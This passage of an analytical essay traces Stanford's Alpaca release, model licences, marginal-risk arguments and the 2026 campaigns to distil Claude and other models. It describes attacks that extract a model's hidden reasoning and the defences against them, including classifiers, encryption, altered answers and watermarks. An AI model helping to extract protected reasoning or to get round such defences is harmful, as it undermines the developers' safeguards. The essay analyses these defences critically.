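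Both projects show how much work the restrictions created for people who took them seriously. Databricks needed thousands of employees to write fewer than a third as many examples as Stanford had bought from OpenAI. Even then, data collected from people may contain a chatbot's text. Henderson and Lemley note that annotators sometimes paste in a model's answers without telling anyone.

Meta removed much of the other obstacle on 18 July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed a special licence, as Targett explains in *Meta’s Llama 2 AI is free and not just for research*. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) also prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. This restriction was much like OpenAI's but slightly broader, because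 it applied whether or not the other model was a competitor.

LMSYS moved Vicuna to Llama 2 with version 1.5. This replaced the base model's research-only licence, but the training conversations still came from ChatGPT, so any doubts about OpenAI's terms remained. Meta dropped its own ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models a year later, with Llama 3.1, according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). In September 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Willison (2026) called this an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old".

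## Would the models have spread if Stanford had kept its data private?

The models would almost certainly have spread anyway, though a few days or weeks later. Stanford's file of 52,002 examples was the quickest way to turn LLaMA into a chatbot in mid-March 2023, but others were already available or soon would be. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues considered the question before they published anything, and AI companies still use versions of their argument.

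### Stanford's argument for release

In the announcement, Taori and colleagues argued roughly as follows:

1. Publishing the recipe shows everybody, including bad actors, that a cheap chatbot is feasible. It may also prompt defensive work, and the benefits to researchers outweigh the risk.
2. The recipe is so simple that people who know it can make the data, code and weights themselves.
3. Once the recipe is public, releasing those files therefore adds "minimal further risk".
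4. Researchers gain a great deal from the files, because they can run controlled comparisons on the same data and models.
5. So Stanford should release the files as well as the recipe.

The first premise is a judgement, and the group had little to support it except the hope that awareness "might incentivize swift defensive action". The third step depends on the word "further", because it counts only the risk added once the recipe is public. Stanford itself was about to make the recipe public, so this step doesn't answer someone who thought it should have published nothing.

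Stanford could not have kept most of the technique private, though, because Wang and colleagues had published Self-Instruct's method, code and data in December 2022. They had also already tried using text-davinci-003 to write the answers. Stanford's main addition was to show that this worked on a small model whose weights people could get.

The fourth premise has held up best. Running the recipe again would produce a different set of 52,000 examples, so two laboratories that each made their own could not tell whether differences in their results came from their methods or their data. The studies of Alpaca's errors and of its training loss all needed Stanford's actual file. On the day of the announcement, Willison posted a link that loaded the file into a searchable database in the reader's browser, so outsiders could search it immediately.

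### How hard was the data to replace?

Any OpenAI customer could have remade the data for less than $500, probably in a day or two. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues collected about a million answers for GPT4All in a week, and at that rate Stanford's 52,000 would take around nine hours. Repeating Stanford's method would probably take longer, because the GPT4All team used a different model and had ready-made prompts.

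Stanford and LMSYS both withheld some material, which also provides some direct evidence. Stanford held back its training code at first and its weights for a month. Eric Wang still had a working adapter on 14 March, without using Stanford's training script. LMSYS never released the conversations it used to train Vicuna, but researchers who wanted them used a similar collection from an anonymous account on Hugging Face.

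Those researchers included Yizhong Wang, Self-Instruct's lead author. *How Far Can Camels Go* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared Alpaca's data with the alternatives by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on twelve public datasets, one at a time. GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 805 requests against those of text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Available from | Average answer, in tokens | Preferred to text-davinci-003 | MMLU score |
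|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 42.3% |
| Self-Instruct | December 2022 | 29 | 5.0% | 30.4% |
| Alpaca | 13 March 2023 | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0% |
| ShareGPT | By April 2023 | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3% |
| Dolly 2.0 | 12 April 2023 | 91 | 13.7% | 45.6% |
| OpenAssistant | Mid-April 2023 | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3% |

Self-Instruct's own data was a poor substitute for Alpaca's. Training on it produced a much less popular model and lowered LLaMA's exam score by almost 12 points. Self-Instruct therefore matters here because its method was already public, and anyone could apply it to a better teacher model.

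ShareGPT was a better source than Alpaca on both the preference figures and the multiple-choice exam. GPT-4's bias towards long answers exaggerates ShareGPT's lead in the preference figures, but the exam doesn't reward length. The hand-written Dolly 2.0 data did about as well as Alpaca's on the exam. So by the middle of April people had at least one better replacement for Stanford's data, and another that avoided OpenAI's terms.

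The base model was harder to replace than Stanford's data. Wang and colleagues also trained several base models of about 7 billion parameters on one mixture of human-written and OpenAI-written data. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, LLaMA's answers beat text-davinci-003's 48.6% of the time, against 23.5% for Pythia and 25.9% for OPT, an earlier open model from Meta. If Meta had managed to keep LLaMA's weights private, it would have held the imitators back far more than Stanford could have by restricting its data.

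### Timing and outcome

The strongest evidence that the release mattered comes from Alpaca-LoRA. Eric Wang added Stanford's full dataset to the project about six hours after Stanford saved its announcement page. Without the file, Wang would have had to pay to generate the answers and wait for them, or find somebody who already had them. A hobbyist might well not have bothered, and alpaca.cpp depended on Wang's adapter.

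Nomic, however, paid for its own data and released a chatbot for laptops on about 28 March. Its laptop program was a modified copy of one written for Alpaca, but that one was built on llama.cpp, which predated Stanford's announcement. So a free chatbot for ordinary computers would probably have appeared by early April anyway. On that estimate, Stanford's file brought it forward by two or three weeks at most.

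The later models needed Stanford's files less than their histories suggest. LMSYS describes Vicuna's training recipe as building "on top of Stanford's alpaca", but the team changed so much of the recipe that they could surely have written the rest themselves. Geng and colleagues took about 11% of Koala's training data from Alpaca's examples, but the version of Koala trained without them did slightly better.

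Keeping the data private would have affected the number and variety of copies more than whether the models spread at all. The Korean version and the larger adapters appeared within days partly because their makers could start from the same free file. Beginners and library developers would have settled on another dataset.

It is harder to say what would have happened if Stanford had announced nothing. Taori and colleagues mentioned three other open projects already working on similar models: OpenChatKit, Open Assistant and CarperAI. LLaMA and ShareGPT were also available. But Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All drew on Alpaca, so nobody can tell how many of their makers would have started when they did without it. The news that a $600 chatbot worked may have sped up the development of such models more than the data did.

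### What people made of it at the time

None of the best-known reactions treated Stanford's file as the decisive leak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, thought the problem was OpenAI's API. In a post of 14 March, quoted in The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, Yudkowsky wrote that a company selling broad access to its model was "giving away your business crown jewels to competitors". Apart from the base model, the expensive part of making a chatbot was the fine-tuning data, and a competitor with its own base model could now get the same result by training on the chatbot's answers.

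Yudkowsky did not expect lawsuits to help much. No court had tested a ban on commercial imitation, and he predicted that if a company did enforce one, people would share the imitations through BitTorrent. He thought a company would need some advantage other than its model's abilities to stay profitable, unless it could hide the model's inputs and outputs or win in court. Within about a week, people were sharing alpaca.cpp's model by torrent, though no lawsuit had prompted them to.

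Yudkowsky's claim that competitors could "nearly-clone" a model was too strong for 2023, when the imitations copied ChatGPT's style better than its abilities. But his point about fine-tuning data was sound. On his view, it hardly mattered whether Stanford released its data, because OpenAI would sell the same text to other customers.

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, put more weight on LLaMA and LoRA. Fortune (2023) reports that his memo circulated inside the company in early April, although the timeline in the published version runs to 15 April. SemiAnalysis published it in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after someone shared it on a public Discord server. Sernau wrote that the LLaMA leak had given outsiders their first capable base model, that LoRA had made it cheap to modify, and that experimenting now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

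Sernau also argued that outsiders could keep building on each other's work by combining improvements from different LoRA adapters, whereas a company that retrained a giant model from scratch threw away the improvements it had made to the old one. He said individuals worried less about licences than companies did. He concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that Google should publish the weights of some of its small models.

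In *Leaked Google document*, Willison (2023) called the memo the most interesting thing he had read about language models in a while. SemiAnalysis and the other researchers it asked disagreed with the memo. The memo's weakest claim was that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Sernau's evidence included Koala's result against ChatGPT, which counted every tie in Koala's favour.

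Sernau also thought that Google's control over how people used its models was "a fiction", because anyone who wanted to do something Google forbade could use a free model instead. This resembles the third step of Stanford's argument. If similar tools are already available, one more release or one fewer restriction makes little difference.

Willison had welcomed Alpaca on the day it appeared. He wrote that LLaMA, as a base model, had "an enormous usability problem". Alpaca showed that a modest number of examples and $100 of computing could fix this even in the smallest version. He was more interested in the proof that a useful chatbot could run on a personal computer than in the model itself, which the licences kept out of commercial products.

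The most critical response came from US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of a subcommittee on technology and the law. On 6 June 2023 they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of LLaMA. They accepted that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that keeping AI inside a few companies could entrench those companies. But they objected that a company can update a central model when people abuse it, while a released model stays available to criminals permanently.

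In their letter to Meta, the senators gave the example of a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, which ChatGPT refused to write but LLaMA wrote. They thought Meta should have foreseen the leak, and asked whether it had considered offering researchers an API or a restricted environment instead of the weights. That was a good question, given how much LLaMA contributed to the models that followed. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that the letter alarmed open-source advocates. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

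### Marginal risk

Stanford's argument is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk after a release and the risk in some baseline:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{release}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known defence of this approach. Percy Liang worked on both this paper and Alpaca. To judge a particular kind of misuse, the paper recommends first describing the threat and who would carry it out, then the existing risk and defences. Only after that does it recommend asking how much risk open models add and how easily society could defend against it, and stating what remains uncertain.

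Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. As of early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. But their method does not always favour release. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and defences were weak.

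The answer depends heavily on the baseline. For Stanford's data file, one could choose at least three:

| Baseline | What the file added |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, available through its website and API | A chatbot that people could run without OpenAI watching or closing their accounts |
| The leaked LLaMA, but no public recipe | A way to make LLaMA follow requests |
| The leaked LLaMA and Stanford's recipe | A saving of up to $500 and perhaps a few days |

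Stanford chose the last baseline. It was the right one for deciding whether to publish the data once the recipe was public, but it makes the effect of any release look small.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) criticises companies for using a similar baseline. As of October 2025, at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they could, under certain conditions, weaken their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with less protection.

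Williams and colleagues point out that this leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions make Stanford's claim of "minimal further risk" less obvious. Anyone who read the announcement knew the recipe, but following it took an OpenAI account, some money and some programming. LLaMA and the data were also far more useful together than apart. The claim was true for skilled programmers but less true for people who needed a ready-made file, at least until other groups published their own chatbots.

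A more serious objection is that small increases add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers keep comparing new models with the riskiest ones already available, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The spring of 2023 is a small example. Stanford, Eric Wang and antimatter15 each built on files that were already public, and each could truthfully have said that their step added little. Yet in about two weeks, the public went from having no capable chatbot of its own to having one that ran on an ordinary laptop.

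*Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the moral version of the objection. *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly and excuses itself because another laboratory does the same. One reader replied with a calculation. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. Going from two developers to three then adds

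$$0.9\,(1-0.2^3) - 0.9\,(1-0.2^2) \approx 0.029$$

or about three percentage points, to a risk that was already 86%. The third developer's contribution looks modest only because the situation was terrible before it arrived. Alpaca was nowhere near as dangerous, but the arithmetic shows why a low marginal risk can't by itself make a release acceptable.

Defenders of marginal risk have accepted part of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally prefers to measure how much AI worsens an existing danger, but warns that each company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right way to assess openness. Two months later, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it a "slippery slope" to judge each new open model against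 the previous one.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly answering different questions. Marginal risk is the right measure of what Stanford's file changed, but a poor guide to whether a whole series of releases was acceptable. Judging the series requires a fixed baseline and someone to track the total risk. Marginal risk also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Those benefits may include safety. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control, though they may also help others make AI more capable.

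Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies still use inconsistent baselines, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) considers it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still compares new models with existing ones but warns that a test at release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. A test of LLaMA at its release on 24 February 2023 would have examined a model that was awkward to use, but three weeks later people were chatting with a fine-tuned version on their laptops.

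### Harm traced to the 2023 models

The senators' letter gives two weak examples of trouble with LLaMA and its descendants. One was that some people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The other was Stanford's closure of the Alpaca demo, which the senators attributed to "incorrect information and troubling responses". They cited a Gizmodo article that did not establish what had gone wrong. The letter also warned that spam, fraud and other crime might follow.

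A short list of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers can't normally see what people do with a model they run on their own computers. If somebody used alpaca.cpp to write scam emails, the victims could not have known that a model wrote them, let alone which one.

The clearest harm to people was the loss of privacy for ShareGPT's users. Stanford's data contained none of their conversations, so keeping it private would not have protected them.

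## Can a developer stop its model's outputs from being used for training?

In early 2023, OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its outputs to build competing models, but no technical measure prevented it. Stanford bought Alpaca's data through an ordinary paid account, and ShareGPT's users had posted their conversations on a public website. Developers have since tried some defences that make copying harder and others that can only show afterwards that it happened. None can rule it out, because customers can keep the text they pay for.

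### Checking customers and their requests

A developer can start by verifying who its customers are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes stricter verification for some kinds of account, including educational ones. Verification works against people who lie about who they are, but the Stanford researchers were academics and would have passed.

Stanford would also have been hard to stop with usage limits. Each request returned up to 16 examples, so the project may have needed only a few thousand requests, which is not unusual for a business customer. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 involved over 16 million exchanges, but these were spread across about 24,000 accounts, an average of around 670 per account.

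Looking for patterns across many requests is more promising. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into suspicious and harmless ones, and looks for large volumes of requests on a few topics, repetitive wording and content that would be valuable for training. In one of its examples, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any analyst might send that request once, but tens of thousands of variations suggest that someone is collecting training data.

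Stanford's requests would have been easy to spot because they all began with the same list of requirements and differed only in the three seed tasks. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic has shut down some accounts less than two hours after they started. At the rate Nomic gathered answers for GPT4All, Stanford would have collected about 11,600 examples in two hours. That might still have been enough, since Chen and colleagues later used 9,229 well-chosen examples to train a model that beat Alpaca.

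Detection has to be very accurate, because honest requests vastly outnumber the others. Anthropic puts the share of harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly block at under 0.1%. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract training data, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. The share of blocked requests that really are extraction attempts is then

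$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.49$$

so about half of the blocked requests would come from honest customers. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, and honest customers pay as well when a classifier makes a mistake.

A developer that blocks distillers also loses money, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic.

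### Hiding the reasoning

The s1 researchers could train on Gemini's reasoning because Google let users see it. Google later hid it, probably because it feared distillation, according to Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2 (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects). OpenAI and Anthropic now protect their models' exact reasoning too.

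A developer that hides its model's reasoning from customers still has to give the model access to it, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic sends the reasoning to the customer's program in encrypted form, and the program sends it back with the next message. On recent models, the API also checks that the conversation before the encrypted part is unchanged, which blocks a known way of making the model reveal its reasoning. If something has changed, the API returns an error, or the customer can let it drop the reasoning and continue. Programs often shorten a conversation as it grows, so some honest developers have had to rewrite their software.

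Anthropic tested how much the exact reasoning is worth to a student. 许 reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much of the benefit this removes depends on the student's score before training, $S$:

$$\frac{80.4 - 71.8}{80.4 - S}$$

If $S$ was 50%, summaries removed only 28% of the gain. If it was 70%, they removed 83%.

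*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found, in an experiment on coding and defensive security, that a student model learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks on hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This improvement covers only the attacks OpenAI tested. Real attackers had already extracted protected reasoning from earlier models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active since early July 2026, that did so without breaking the company's encryption.

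O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, because it often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. This seems a more serious drawback than the rewritten software, at least for companies that let agents work unattended.

None of this would have hindered Stanford, because text-davinci-003 answered without a separate chain of thought, so OpenAI had no reasoning to hide.

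### Answers that teach less

A developer can also change the text itself. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to choose a model's words so that its reasoning remains useful to the customer but makes poor training material. In simplified form, the probability of choosing token $v$ is proportional to

$$p(v)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda h(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's ordinary probability for the token and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. The new part is $h(v)$, an estimate of how much a student would be harmed by training on that token, made with a stand-in for the student. Raising $\lambda$ spoils the text more for students but also makes the teacher more likely to go wrong.

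The method did better than making the teacher's choices more random. In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, a co-author compared samples for which the teacher's accuracy was 80%. The altered ones reduced the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Most of the altered reasoning looked sensible, but it contained odd fragments, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that people could get around the method by filtering the text.

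Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, nonetheless recommended a similar measure in a joint advisory of September 2026. They told developers to alter responses subtly when they suspect distillation. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing it, and so would be less able to complain than one whose request is blocked.

### Proving it afterwards

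Watermarking a model's outputs doesn't prevent others from training on them, but it can leave evidence that they did. Stanford's watermark was meant to identify text from the Alpaca demo, and the same method might identify a model trained on watermarked text. If a model produces certain "green" tokens more often than usual after each word, another model trained on enough of its text may do the same to a lesser degree.

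Suppose half of all tokens are green and a fraction $0.5 + \delta$ of the student's tokens turn out to be green. The score used for the Alpaca watermark is then

$$z = 2\delta\sqrt{T}$$

for a text of $T$ tokens. With a green share of 51%, the score reaches 5 after 62,500 tokens, or about 960 answers as long as Alpaca's. A single short answer reveals almost nothing, but a developer can question a public student until it has enough text. The calculation assumes independent tokens, so the developer would have to avoid counting the same phrase again and again.

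The developer must have watermarked the teacher's answers before anyone collected them. Rewriting the answers or mixing them with a lot of other text weakens the trace. A positive result shows only that the student learned from the teacher's text, not how its developer got that text. If ChatGPT's answers had carried such a watermark, Vicuna would have tested positive even though LMSYS took the conversations from ShareGPT.

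Some models trained on another model's outputs can be identified without a watermark. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that some Chinese models' responses identify them as Claude because they were trained on Claude's outputs. Such responses are good evidence of what text a model learned from, but that text may have come from the web, which now contains many chatbot answers that anyone can collect.

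A developer can use its own records to identify who made the requests. Anthropic says it linked its February cases to particular companies partly through technical data about the requests, which in some cases matched individual researchers or the public profiles of senior staff. Even then, the remedy may be weak. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had alleged as a breach of their terms of use, which is a contractual violation.

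### Text that users publish

ShareGPT is a harder case because the people who copied its conversations never had to query ChatGPT.

| Defence | Purpose | Effect on conversations that users publish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and usage limits | Prevent copying | None |
| Detection of bulk requests | Prevent copying and identify the customer | None |
| Hidden reasoning | Prevent copying of the reasoning | The reasoning stays hidden, but anyone can train on the answers |
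| Altered answers | Make copying less useful | Students learn less, if the developer alters every user's answers |
| Watermark | Prove copying | The mark stays in the text and may leave a trace in a student |

OpenAI could have made the ShareGPT data less useful only by altering ChatGPT's answers. It would have had to alter them for everyone from the day ChatGPT launched, because no defence can be added to a conversation that is already online.

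On Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that reasoning. A 2026 version of ShareGPT would therefore contain Claude's answers but not its private reasoning. Such transcripts still have value. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some of the accused labs bought users' transcripts from third parties.

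Lambert suggests that a company worried enough about distillation could close its API and offer a model only in its own products. That would make bulk collection harder, but it would not have prevented ShareGPT. When the site opened in December 2022, ChatGPT was available only on OpenAI's website.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It named seven labs in a September report. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them.

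| Lab | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Compared with Alpaca's 52,002 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | 3 times |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | 65 times |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | 250 times |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 8 times |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 2,900 times |
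| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 440 times |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 65 times |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 230 times |

The periods differ too much to rank the labs by their totals. But The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, Alibaba would match Alpaca's total about every 25 minutes.

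Exchanges also tend to be much longer than Alpaca's examples. Lambert guessed that each exchange in the February campaigns contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would total 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Alpaca's whole dataset has 4.4 million tokens. Open datasets have grown too, but by less. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning dataset, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

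The labs wanted different things from Claude than Stanford had wanted from text-davinci-003. According to Anthropic's February post, Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted coding, tool use and agentic abilities. DeepSeek collected reasoning and had Claude grade answers, and those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

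In their advisory, the US agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

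The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 first came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for later versions of its models, but not in the period the agencies give. This is a reason not to rely on the details of the accusation, though it doesn't show that the accusation is false.

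China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US claims as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes.

### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. These methods include protecting reasoning, using classifiers, and imposing tighter limits and charges on accounts that keep trying to extract the reasoning. The underlying measure is the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes as "10 to 100 times lower" than before, equivalent to a fall of 90 to 99%.

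Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If it detects a share $d_0$ of the extracted tokens before the change and $d_1$ afterwards, and the true amounts are $E_0$ and $E_1$, then the measured fall is

$$1 - \frac{d_1 E_1}{d_0 E_0}$$

If extraction stayed the same but Anthropic's detection rate dropped from 80% to 8%, the formula would also give 90%. There is no evidence that this happened, and the new checks should stop some attempts outright. But an outsider can't tell whether extraction has fallen or has only become harder to detect.

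The measure also does not cover final answers, which were all that Stanford and LMSYS used, or copying from other companies' models. Anthropic itself warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protection. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which argues for government action, calls the industry's defences "necessary, but insufficient".

The remaining 1 to 10% could be a lot. The same reduction would have left between 1.5 and 15 million of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba. Even the lower figure is about 29 times the size of Alpaca's dataset, and the s1 group needed only 1,000 samples to improve a model's reasoning. A 90% reduction may therefore raise a large campaign's costs without stopping it.

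### How much of Chinese progress comes from distillation?

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Several people who train models doubt that distillation matters that much. Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the 150 to 400 billion tokens from the other two campaigns could meaningfully help. His point about DeepSeek was reasonable in February, but the 12.1 million exchanges reported for July are about 80 times as many.

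*How distillation is used today* argues more generally that distilled text is most useful near the start of a model's later training, where it gives the model its first examples of how to reason or work in a new field. The lab must then generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning involves training a model on its own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. Lambert expects distillation to contribute less as labs put more effort into reinforcement learning.

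*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the start-up Zyphra, argues that American labs do something much like distillation when they pay experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese labs could hire experts too but find models cheaper. It also notes that DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, without any examples to start from. The result was less efficient and somewhat odd, but it worked. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that ending distillation would set some labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies.

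Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the model that others are copying and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, while Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both distil other models in their own work. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any influence. The agencies may have evidence that Lambert has not seen, but they got DeepSeek's dates wrong, so it is hard to accept their claim without seeing that evidence.

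Makers of small models would probably lose the most if they could no longer train on a stronger model's outputs, because DeepSeek got better results by training a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions than by reinforcement learning alone. But the stronger model doesn't necessarily have to be a closed American one. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to distil. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he cites Nvidia's latest Nemotron models, which were trained largely on the outputs of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.
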